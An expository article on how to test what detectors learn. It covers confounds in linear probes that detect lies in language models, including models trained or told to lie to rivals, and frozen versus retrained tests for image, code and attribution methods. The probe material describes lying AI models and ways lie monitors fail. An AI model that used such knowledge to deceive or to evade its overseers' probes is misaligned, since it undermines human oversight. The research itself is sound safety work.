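A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. To train a probe, researchers run honest and dishonest replies through the model, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

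P(lie) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) describe linear probes as the lie detectors that need the least computation, because scoring a reply takes one multiplication of w by h and no extra run of the language model.

Retraining a probe also takes little compute, because only w and b change. The experimenter runs each new training set through the language model once and fits the regression again. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for a single comparison in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, far more runs than would be practical with a large image detector. The training seed matters little, since a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has only one best solution.

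But a probe often has more weights than training examples. Its training is then underspecified, meaning that many choices of w fit the examples perfectly but rank other replies differently.

### What usually goes with a true answer

Developers train language models to be truthful and to follow instructions, so in ordinary conversation the true answer is usually also the model's most likely answer and the one the user asked for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between truth and likelihood by comparing models' ordinary answers with false answers that the same models gave while playing a character. The true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs. A probe trained on such pairs could learn likelihood or compliance instead of truth.

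Some training sets have a more obvious confound in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In an instruction pair, the same factual statement follows two different prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The experimenter writes the statement into the model's reply, and the probe learns to predict which prompt came before it, so the label doesn't depend on whether the model lied. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input covers "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

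### Setting truth against each confound

von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on three sets of questions in which truth and a suspected confound point in opposite directions. These are reversed test sets, like the one with compressed generated images and uncompressed photographs.

- In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz that awards points for false answers. By the last round, the false answer is much more probable than the true one.
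- In the persona belief test, the model plays a character such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her.
- In the compliance test, the system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For "What is 7+6?", the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The researchers also built a larger test with 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Three language models answered 1,486 questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, and the researchers kept only the questions where the character's answer was false. A probe could do well on these replies just by recognising the system prompt, so in a second version, the shared-persona test, the researchers placed both replies after the character's prompt.

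The table gives AUROC for probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
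| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer falsely (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The six earlier probes have similar scores in the first column but very different scores in the second. All six score below chance on the compliance test, most of them far below. If the strange format had merely added noise to their predictions, their scores would have been closer to 0.5.

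A score near 0 shows that compliance affected the probes' outputs more than truth did on these questions, but not that truth had no effect. The test replies are bare numbers in brackets, so a probe trained on sentences about cities may detect little about whether they are true, and even a slight sensitivity to compliance could then determine the ranking. The result also varies between language models. The probe in the sixth row scored 0.032 on Llama, but a probe trained on the same data scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model.

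The compliance test also does not predict which probes will fail with a shared persona. The probe with the lowest compliance score in the table has the best shared-persona score of the six. Obeying a rule about brackets may be too different from staying in character for one test to predict the results of the other.

The shared-persona scores could have another explanation. The true replies in that test were written under a different prompt, and text the model wouldn't have produced itself might disturb a probe. To check this, the researchers placed both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt, which makes the false reply the foreign one. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 instead of 0.328, so foreign text alone doesn't explain its failure. (The high score isn't evidence of reliability either, because truth again goes with likelihood and compliance under that prompt.)

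### Adding orders to answer falsely

The first and last rows of the table come close to a retraining test. Von Klinski and colleagues call the first probe Marks/Bürger Lie, after the researchers whose data and methods it uses. They trained it on true and false statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, half of them negated. For the new probe, they added questions with an order to give the wrong answer. In one example, the order in the system prompt is always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The reply "Yes" counts as honest although it disobeys the order. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the obedient false answer, so the true answer in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely.

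The two probes read the same layer of Llama at the same token. With the added questions, the compliance score rose from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.976. But the new training data also included a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements. The researchers separated the changes in an appendix, starting from an older version of the probe:

| Change, added to those above it | Shared persona | Persona belief | Compliance |
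|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, read at the end of a plain statement | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that marks the end of a reply | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Statements placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Orders to answer falsely, same two topics | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Element symbols | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The third topic made almost no difference, so the improvement over Marks/Bürger Lie came from the orders to answer falsely, or something that came with them. The largest gain on the shared-persona test, 0.29, came earlier, from reading the activations at a different token rather than from the choice of examples.

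The researchers acknowledge that the perfect compliance score is less impressive than it looks, because they designed the training data to break that link. The shared-persona result is more informative, since the training data contained no characters. But it doesn't show that the conflict between truth and obedience caused the improvement, because the added examples also introduced yes-or-no questions and new system prompts. The missing control is a probe trained on the same questions, but with instructions to answer correctly. If that probe scored about 0.89 with a shared persona, the conflict would be the likely cause.

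Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the tests for likelihood and persona belief and 0.990 on the test for compliance, but only 0.171 on the shared-persona test, where it ranked the replies mostly the wrong way round. The first three tests don't capture whatever caused this.

This probe may follow a different definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, whatever character it is playing. A flat-earther, however, would be lying by their own standards if they said the Earth is round, and a question about lying might lead the model to apply that standard. The persona belief test could miss this because it only describes Nora's opinion about one sum and doesn't ask the model to adopt it. Whether it is a fault to judge lies by the character's beliefs depends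 on what the detector is for. The researchers chose their definition because users see the same false claim whether or not the character believes it.

The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on both versions of the persona test in all three models. It scored lower on some fictional characters, and on Gemma 3 its shared-persona score for the wizard was 0.693.

### When two labels always agree

In ordinary training data, truth and compliance usually agree. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied the extreme case, which he calls perfect aliasing, where two possible labels agree on every training example. The data then can't be used to determine which of the two a probe has learned.

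In one experiment, a system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the user supplies a new code for each trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same bit.

Let *t* be the true bit and *a* the answer the game prescribes. On ally trials, a = t, so a probe trained on those trials to detect the truth gets exactly the same examples and labels as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. They are the same probe and give every trial the same score *s*.

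On rival trials, a = 1 − t. Take a random rival trial X₁ whose true bit is 1 and another, X₀, whose true bit is 0. The probe's AUROC for truth is

AUROC(t) = P[s(X₁) > s(X₀)] + ½ P[s(X₁) = s(X₀)]

For the prescribed answer the positives and negatives change places, because a is 1 exactly when t is 0:

AUROC(a) = P[s(X₀) > s(X₁)] + ½ P[s(X₁) = s(X₀)]

One of the two scores must be higher, or they must be equal. These three probabilities add up to 1, so

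AUROC(t) + AUROC(a) = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of truth thus scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone and holds for any probe trained on ally trials. If a truth probe had tracked the prescribed answer all along, we would expect it to fall below chance on a model that lies. A below-chance score therefore does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

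Jayabahu then trained new probes on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label. In the mixture, truth and the prescribed answer no longer agree. These are results at the final layer, scored on rival trials:

| Language model | Rivals told a falsehood | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for lying to rivals (average of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
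| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to lie to rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, less successful training | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The true bit was therefore still available at the final layer of the models that lied. As Jayabahu notes, the mixed training sets had about 700 examples and the ally sets about 350, and he ran no size-matched control. I doubt the size difference explains the change from 0.006 to 1.000, because the two labels would still have been identical with more ally trials, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

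The last row shows that identical labels don't force a probe to invert. That model had learned to tell every rival the same value, which was false about half the time, and its ally-trained probe still ranked most rival trials correctly. In the successful Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe also ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and inverted only towards the end of the network. The model always gave the prescribed answer in those runs, so they can't show whether the probe at late layers tracked the prescribed answer or the answer the model was about to give.

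The system prompt states the secret bit, so a probe that finds it may just be detecting a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to compare two numbers to work out the bit. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Simple copying doesn't explain that delay. However, this model had only been told to lie, and it lied to rivals less reliably. Mixed training also needs labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

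Jayabahu extends the argument to instruction pairs in which the model writes its own replies. Let d₁ be the share of false answers under the honest instruction and d₂ the share under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of each, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree on a share of examples equal to

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

If the model always obeys, the share is 1 and the two labels can't be told apart. Any examples where it disobeys show which label the probe follows.

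In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions under an honest or a deceptive instruction, and 38% of its supposedly deceptive replies contained the right answer. If all its honest replies were true, labelling replies by instruction gives the same result as labelling them by truth for about 81% of the examples. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 for the deceptive replies that lacked the right answer and 0.998 for those that contained it, so it had evidently learned to detect the instruction to lie. Kumar's check for lies was crude, since it counted a reply about "World War II" as false when the expected answer was "WWII". But that kind of error puts true replies in the first group, and the evidence that the probe detects the instruction comes from its score on the second.

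### When refitting creates the difference

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model they want to compare. Jayabahu's second experiment shows that retraining the probe can produce a difference by itself. He gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen versions of the instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the bit might be unwise to a strict order to lie every time. The model's weights stayed the same.

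He trained one probe on ally trials with a reference instruction, then used it unchanged on the other fourteen versions. Its AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he instead trained a new probe on each version's ally trials, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

The two probes differed most under the strictest order. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The frozen probe's score shows that the truth was still readable in the same way as before, and that the refitted probe had learned a different rule. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might wrongly conclude that strict orders make the model hide the truth. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the low score, since it lied at almost the same rate, about 80%, in another version whose refitted probe scored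 0.998.

A frozen probe isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu trained probes on mixed trials with a stated bit, then applied them unchanged to the task in which the model had to infer the bit. One probe's score fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. He scored the frozen and refitted probes on different sets of trials, so the size of the gap is approximate, but the frozen probe clearly failed to transfer. He recommends reporting both scores before attributing a difference to the language model.

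### Prompts, facts and writing style

Natarajan and colleagues used their 2,000 probes to find out which choices in building an instruction-pair probe matter most. They varied the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
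| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A simpler explanation for the contrast is that the prompt supplies the label, so changing the prompt changes what the probe learns to detect, while changing the facts does not change the label. The shares also depend on the options the researchers tried, and their sets of facts all consisted of fairly simple statements. When von Klinski and colleagues changed the content more radically, by adding examples in which truth and obedience conflict, the effect was large.

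Choosing a suitable prompt can help. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the standard prompt pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. But the researchers picked that pair after seeing the results on the same questions. When they chose a single probe using separate data, it averaged 0.721 over ten datasets, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe.

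Kumar tested whether training probes on more varied writing makes them more robust. Gemma 3 models answered questions honestly or falsely in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

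Kumar describes the second result as a recovery from a collapse, because an earlier probe on the larger model had averaged 0.485. That probe read layer 27, while the later ones read layer 34. On the same four unseen styles, the change of layer seems to account for the rise from 0.485 to 0.921, and the added styles seem to account for the remaining 0.062. Adding styles also enlarged the training set, and there was no control matched for size. Kumar acknowledges that the improved probe may simply be better at recognising an order to lie in unfamiliar prose, since the instruction still determined the label.

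### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The wording of a reply can be a confound too. Al Zami and colleagues examined a dataset in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset without using any activations.

To remove this cue, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They had built several detectors from the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. At Llama's middle layer, the main versions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than randomly chosen weights might.

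Another detector did better on some models. The researchers collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials after all of them. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the probe's weights. The probe separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But the questions still differed, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. The classifier was still right 86% of the time on a second set with matched pairs of questions, so a probe could use differences in wording there too.

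## What retraining cannot show about the original model

In Jayabahu's experiment, a frozen probe and a refitted one led to opposite conclusions about the same language model. Other retraining tests can mislead in a similar way because the retrained detector has different weights from the original, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the original.

Retraining provides only limited indirect evidence about the original model, because a training recipe doesn't always produce the same features. A new seed alone can change how much a model relies on a shortcut, and a dataset variant changes the training data too. Training a detector on data without compression marks can't directly show how much another detector used them.

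### The dispute over remove-and-retrain

Researchers have debated this problem mostly for attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a model's answer. They commonly checked these scores by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the model's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that something has to replace the deleted pixels, and accuracy may fall just because the model was not trained on such images.

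In one experiment, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the evidence.

The remove-and-retrain benchmark, or ROAR, replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in both the training and test images. It then trains five new networks and compares their accuracy with that of networks trained on images with pixels replaced at random. Three common attribution methods did worse than random selection at identifying important pixels, although they had seemed to work when the original network was tested without retraining.

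Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, agree that blacking out pixels distorts tests of a model that has not been retrained. Their ResNet-50 tended to classify the altered images as mazes or crossword puzzles, regardless of which parts were missing. But they warn that results from a retrained model "might not hold for the original model", and they propose a way to avoid retraining for some networks.

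A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and processes each as a separate token, so an experimenter can leave squares out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet and a transformer with a random half of the squares missing. Retraining greatly changed how the ResNet reacted to missing squares but hardly changed how the transformer did. They conclude that a transformer can be tested with its original weights.

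They also compared explanations by removing the squares that each ranked highest. The ordinary ResNet's own explanations changed its answers no faster than random ones did. The transformer's own explanations worked best, as they should if they reflect what the network uses.

This retraining differed from ROAR. Jain and colleagues describe ROAR as training with random pixels blacked out, but in ROAR, Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels and train a separate network for each ranking. The transformer result therefore shows that this network still works with missing squares, but not that ROAR would rank explanations the same way. Leaving out tokens also works only for a confound with a known location, such as the metal marker in an X-ray, and can't remove compression marks that cover the whole image.

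### Two questions in one small example

An example that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining also shows what it can miss. They generated lists of 16 numbers with the formula

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero for 12 of the 16 numbers, so only four depend on z. The term η is random noise that all 16 share, in proportions given by d, and ε is a small amount of separate noise.

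Hooker and colleagues then tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative numbers first. The frozen linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models kept theirs until the informative numbers began to be removed. The researchers take this as evidence that the frozen test is misleading.

The frozen model uses the 12 uninformative numbers to help estimate and subtract the shared noise, which is about ten times as large as the signal. Removing these numbers breaks the correction, but a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the other four alone.

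Both results are correct, but they address different questions. The frozen test shows that this particular model depends on the 12 numbers, and retraining shows that another model can do without them. Hooker and colleagues have the stronger case on how much evidence remains in the data, and Jain and colleagues on why one finished model gives its answers.

If the score falls after retraining, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. This is reasonable, because if the original had performed well without using them, retraining would probably have produced another model that did the same. The argument assumes that the removal damaged nothing else and that the training settings suit the new data. If the score doesn't fall, there is no similar argument that the original model ignored the removed inputs.

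A fall in the score is much weaker evidence that an attribution map describes the original model. Song and colleagues explain this with the data processing inequality. Let A be the map for an image X, let Z stand for the model and attribution method behind it, and let k be a step such as blurring, which uses only the map. Then

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model. Yet two kinds of smoothing improved the average ROAR result in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because using blurry maps means removing more coherent parts of a picture.

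They also give an example with two random pixels, where the label equals the first. Suppose a map points to each pixel half the time, depending on the model. If the experimenter sets the chosen pixel to zero, the best retrained classifier can still be right 75% of the time. A rule that always removes the first pixel reduces this to 50%, which counts as a better result under ROAR, even though the rule contains no information about the model.

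### When another cue takes over

A retrained detector can keep its score after losing a feature the original relied on. The simplest reason is that another feature also separates the images. Suppose that file format and image size each separate real from generated images perfectly, and that the original detector uses only format. A detector retrained on data without the format difference can use size instead and keep the same score.

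| Property equalised | Original detector, frozen | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Format | 50% | 100% |
| Size | 100% | 100% |
| Format and size | 50% | 70% |

After the experimenter equalises format, the retrained detector uses size instead and still scores 100%. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that format had never mattered, although the original detector used only format. The frozen test correctly shows that dependence on format.

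Removing either format or size alone does not lower the retrained detectors' scores, but removing both lowers them by 30 points. When the two are removed one after the other, the whole loss appears at the second removal, whichever property goes first. Neither order shows how much the original detector used each property.

Frozen tests can have the same problem. If the original detector classified an image as generated whenever it found either cue, equalising only one would leave the detector's score at 100%. An experimenter therefore needs to remove suspected cues together in frozen tests too.

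Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to deal with redundancy in text. One of their examples is the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Even if the original model uses only "great", a model retrained without that word can recognise the review as positive from "liked".

Recursive ROAR recalculates the importance of the words after each round of retraining. For example, the first round might mask "great". If the retrained model then relies on "liked", the next round masks that word too. Each round usually masks another 10% of the words to save computing time. On the task with 16 numbers, Recursive ROAR matched the correct removal order exactly, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On a set of medical records with many redundant words, one attribution method appeared faithful only in the recursive test.

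However, the later rankings come from the retrained models. "Liked" enters the list because the second model used it, though the original may have ignored it. The sequence shows which cues models trained with the same recipe use as other cues are removed. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can evaluate an architecture but not a specific trained model. They repeat the training with five seeds to estimate how a typical model behaves.

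An experimenter could use the same procedure on a detector by equalising format, looking for another feature that the retrained detector might rely on, and equalising that as well. Testing every combination soon requires many training runs. Five suspected features have 32 combinations, which would take 160 runs with five seeds each.

A smaller design uses the original data, a variant without any of the five suspected confounds, and five more variants that each restore one of them. This takes 35 runs and shows which properties are useful by themselves. It would miss any pair of properties that predicts the label only in combination, like the planted code words in the experiment by Feng and colleagues.

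### A good score may come from another confound

Suppose the detector retrained without differences in format or size had scored 95% instead of 70%. That score would not show that it had learned generator traces, because it might have learned a watermark, a difference in subject matter, or something nobody had thought to check.

Experimenters can equalise only the confounds they suspect, so others may remain in the data. The detectors trained on reconstructed photographs, for example, learned to use marks of WebP compression.

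Changing the target signal doesn't require a complete list of confounds. The experimenter takes an example that the detector classifies correctly and removes the evidence that defines the example's class, leaving everything else unchanged, including any unknown confounds. If the detector gives the same answer as before, that evidence wasn't necessary for its answer.

### Removing the vulnerability from the code

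*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to detectors of security flaws in program code. Code suits the test well because a small edit can remove a flaw completely. In one example, a program reserves 10 bytes of memory and copies in 10 whole numbers, which normally need 40 bytes. Reserving more memory or copying less fixes the flaw.

The researchers trained five published detector designs on SARD, a large public collection of flawed and repaired programs. Without retraining the detectors, they then edited flawed programs in two ways. Some edits removed the flaw, while others changed the code but kept the flaw, for example by reserving even less memory. They checked the edits by hand in 363 files.

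On average, the detectors wrongly changed their answer after only about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw, but they failed to change it after about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw. The table gives unweighted averages over the kinds of flaw tested.

| Detector | Changed answer although the flaw remained | Kept answer although the flaw was gone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 1% | 72% |
| ReVeal | 1% | 90% |
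| DeepDFA | 2% | 89% |
| LineVul | 0% | 100% |
| SySeVR | 6% | 70% |

LineVul never changed its answer after either kind of edit (second and third columns). A program that called every file vulnerable would have the same results, so stability under harmless edits is not evidence that a detector recognises the flaw.

The averages combine results that vary widely by type of flaw. SySeVR changed its answer after 92% of the edits that fixed a "double free", where a program releases the same memory twice, but it never did so after edits that fixed two kinds of buffer error. The formula also counts every unchanged answer as a failure. Unless the researchers excluded flaws that a detector missed before the edit, some of these answers were correct, because the edit had removed the flaw.

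Unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation than in many frozen tests, because SARD contains both flawed programs and their repaired versions. But the edits sometimes change only one number, and a detector may miss a difference that small. It would still be missing the evidence that makes the program unsafe, but the test wouldn't show which other evidence it used.

Das and colleagues tested trained detectors by inserting harmless code, a condition that can never be true, at the start of each function. This reduced recall, the share of flawed programs found, by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal. They found a possible reason in the training data, where 326 files contained repairs made with impossible conditions, such as a check whether 5 differs from 5. The detectors may have learned that such a condition marks repaired code.

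Das and colleagues recommend removing these conditions from datasets or filtering them out before training, but they report no detectors retrained without them. Retraining the same detector designs without the conditions would show whether their presence in SARD caused the sensitivity. The designs would have to stay the same because they may also affect sensitivity. DeepDFA, which processes code differently from the other two detectors, was almost unaffected by the added condition. Das and colleagues also tested original weights they had trained themselves, so the results apply to the published designs trained on SARD and only indirectly to any weights that other developers have released.

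### Attribution maps on the original weights

Attribution maps also use the original weights and are much easier to produce than a set of edited programs. In a well-known case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira et al., 2026) tested whether such a map would have looked different if the watermark had been irrelevant.

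Networks were trained to separate cats from dogs on three versions of the same images. The first had no watermarks. In the second, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the third, the watermark appeared on a random half of the pictures of each animal. The table gives AUROC averaged over five data splits, with five initializations for each split.

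| Training images | Tested with class-dependent watermarks | Tested with random watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent watermarks | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Random watermarks | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row evidently relied on the watermark. Their score fell by 0.133 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, while the score of the networks trained with random watermarks hardly changed.

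The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. All five attribution methods gave the watermark area about twice the image's average importance when a watermark was present, and about average importance when it was absent. Across the three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance. Whether the training watermarks were class-dependent or random explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was even higher in networks trained without watermarks.

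Clark and colleagues suggest that the maps mainly follow bright or sharply defined parts of a picture. An edge filter that uses no trained network produced similar maps. When they reversed the colour coding so that darker pixels had higher values, the networks performed about as well as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

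The study's researchers took the absolute value of every importance score, which discarded whether the watermark pushed the answer towards "dog" or "cat". Signed maps might have separated the networks better, and this limitation could matter for detectors. A network trained with random watermarks may also use the marked area to correct for the extra brightness, much as the linear model used uninformative numbers to cancel noise, so high importance is not always a mistake.

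A map can therefore help identify a possible confound, but it can't show that the detector relies on that confound without a comparison. The experimenter can make the same kind of map for a detector retrained on data in which the suspected confound is random. If the two maps look alike, the original map isn't evidence of a shortcut.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can also leave both the input and the weights alone and change the activations inside the detector. They might train a probe to predict the length of the opening silence from a speech detector's activations h, and scale the probe's weights to a vector v of length 1. They then replace h with

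h′ = h − (h · v)v

and run the rest of the detector as usual. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v. If the score changes much more than it does after the removal of a random direction, the detector probably uses something encoded there.

The same direction may also encode traces of synthesis, so this test can damage the target signal. It can also miss a redundant cue, because other directions may encode silence too. Changes to the input have the same two problems. A probe that predicts silence isn't enough by itself, as the WavLM experiments showed.

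### Matching the claim to the test

The table uses file format as the suspected confound. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Format predicts the label in this dataset | A small classifier trained on format alone | "Format alone gives an AUROC of 0.98 on this dataset." |
| This recipe produces detectors that rely on format | Training on the original data and a variant with several seeds, then testing every detector on a set with the formats reversed | "All five detectors trained on the original data followed format when it conflicted with the label." |
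| The released detector relies on format | Frozen tests on the released weights, with each class altered separately and related cues removed together | "Compressing real photographs makes the released detector more likely to call them real." |
| The recipe can do well without the difference in format | Retraining on the variant, with a size-matched control if needed and an external test set | "Without this difference, the recipe reaches 88% on the variant and 80% on the external set." |
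| A detector uses generator traces | Pairs that differ only in those traces, and checks for new marks left by the editing | "Adding decoder traces to a photograph raises the detector's score." |

If the original weights are available, the frozen test should usually come first because it takes little compute and tests the original model directly. Retraining and a reversed test set can then help explain a drop in performance. If the weights aren't available, researchers should state their finding as one about the recipe and the dataset, not the released detector.

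Results that show no change need the most careful wording. If a detector retrained on equally compressed images matches the original's score on its own test set, the result shows that detectors trained with this recipe can reach the same score without a difference in compression. It doesn't show that the original detector ignored compression or that the new detector has learned generator traces.
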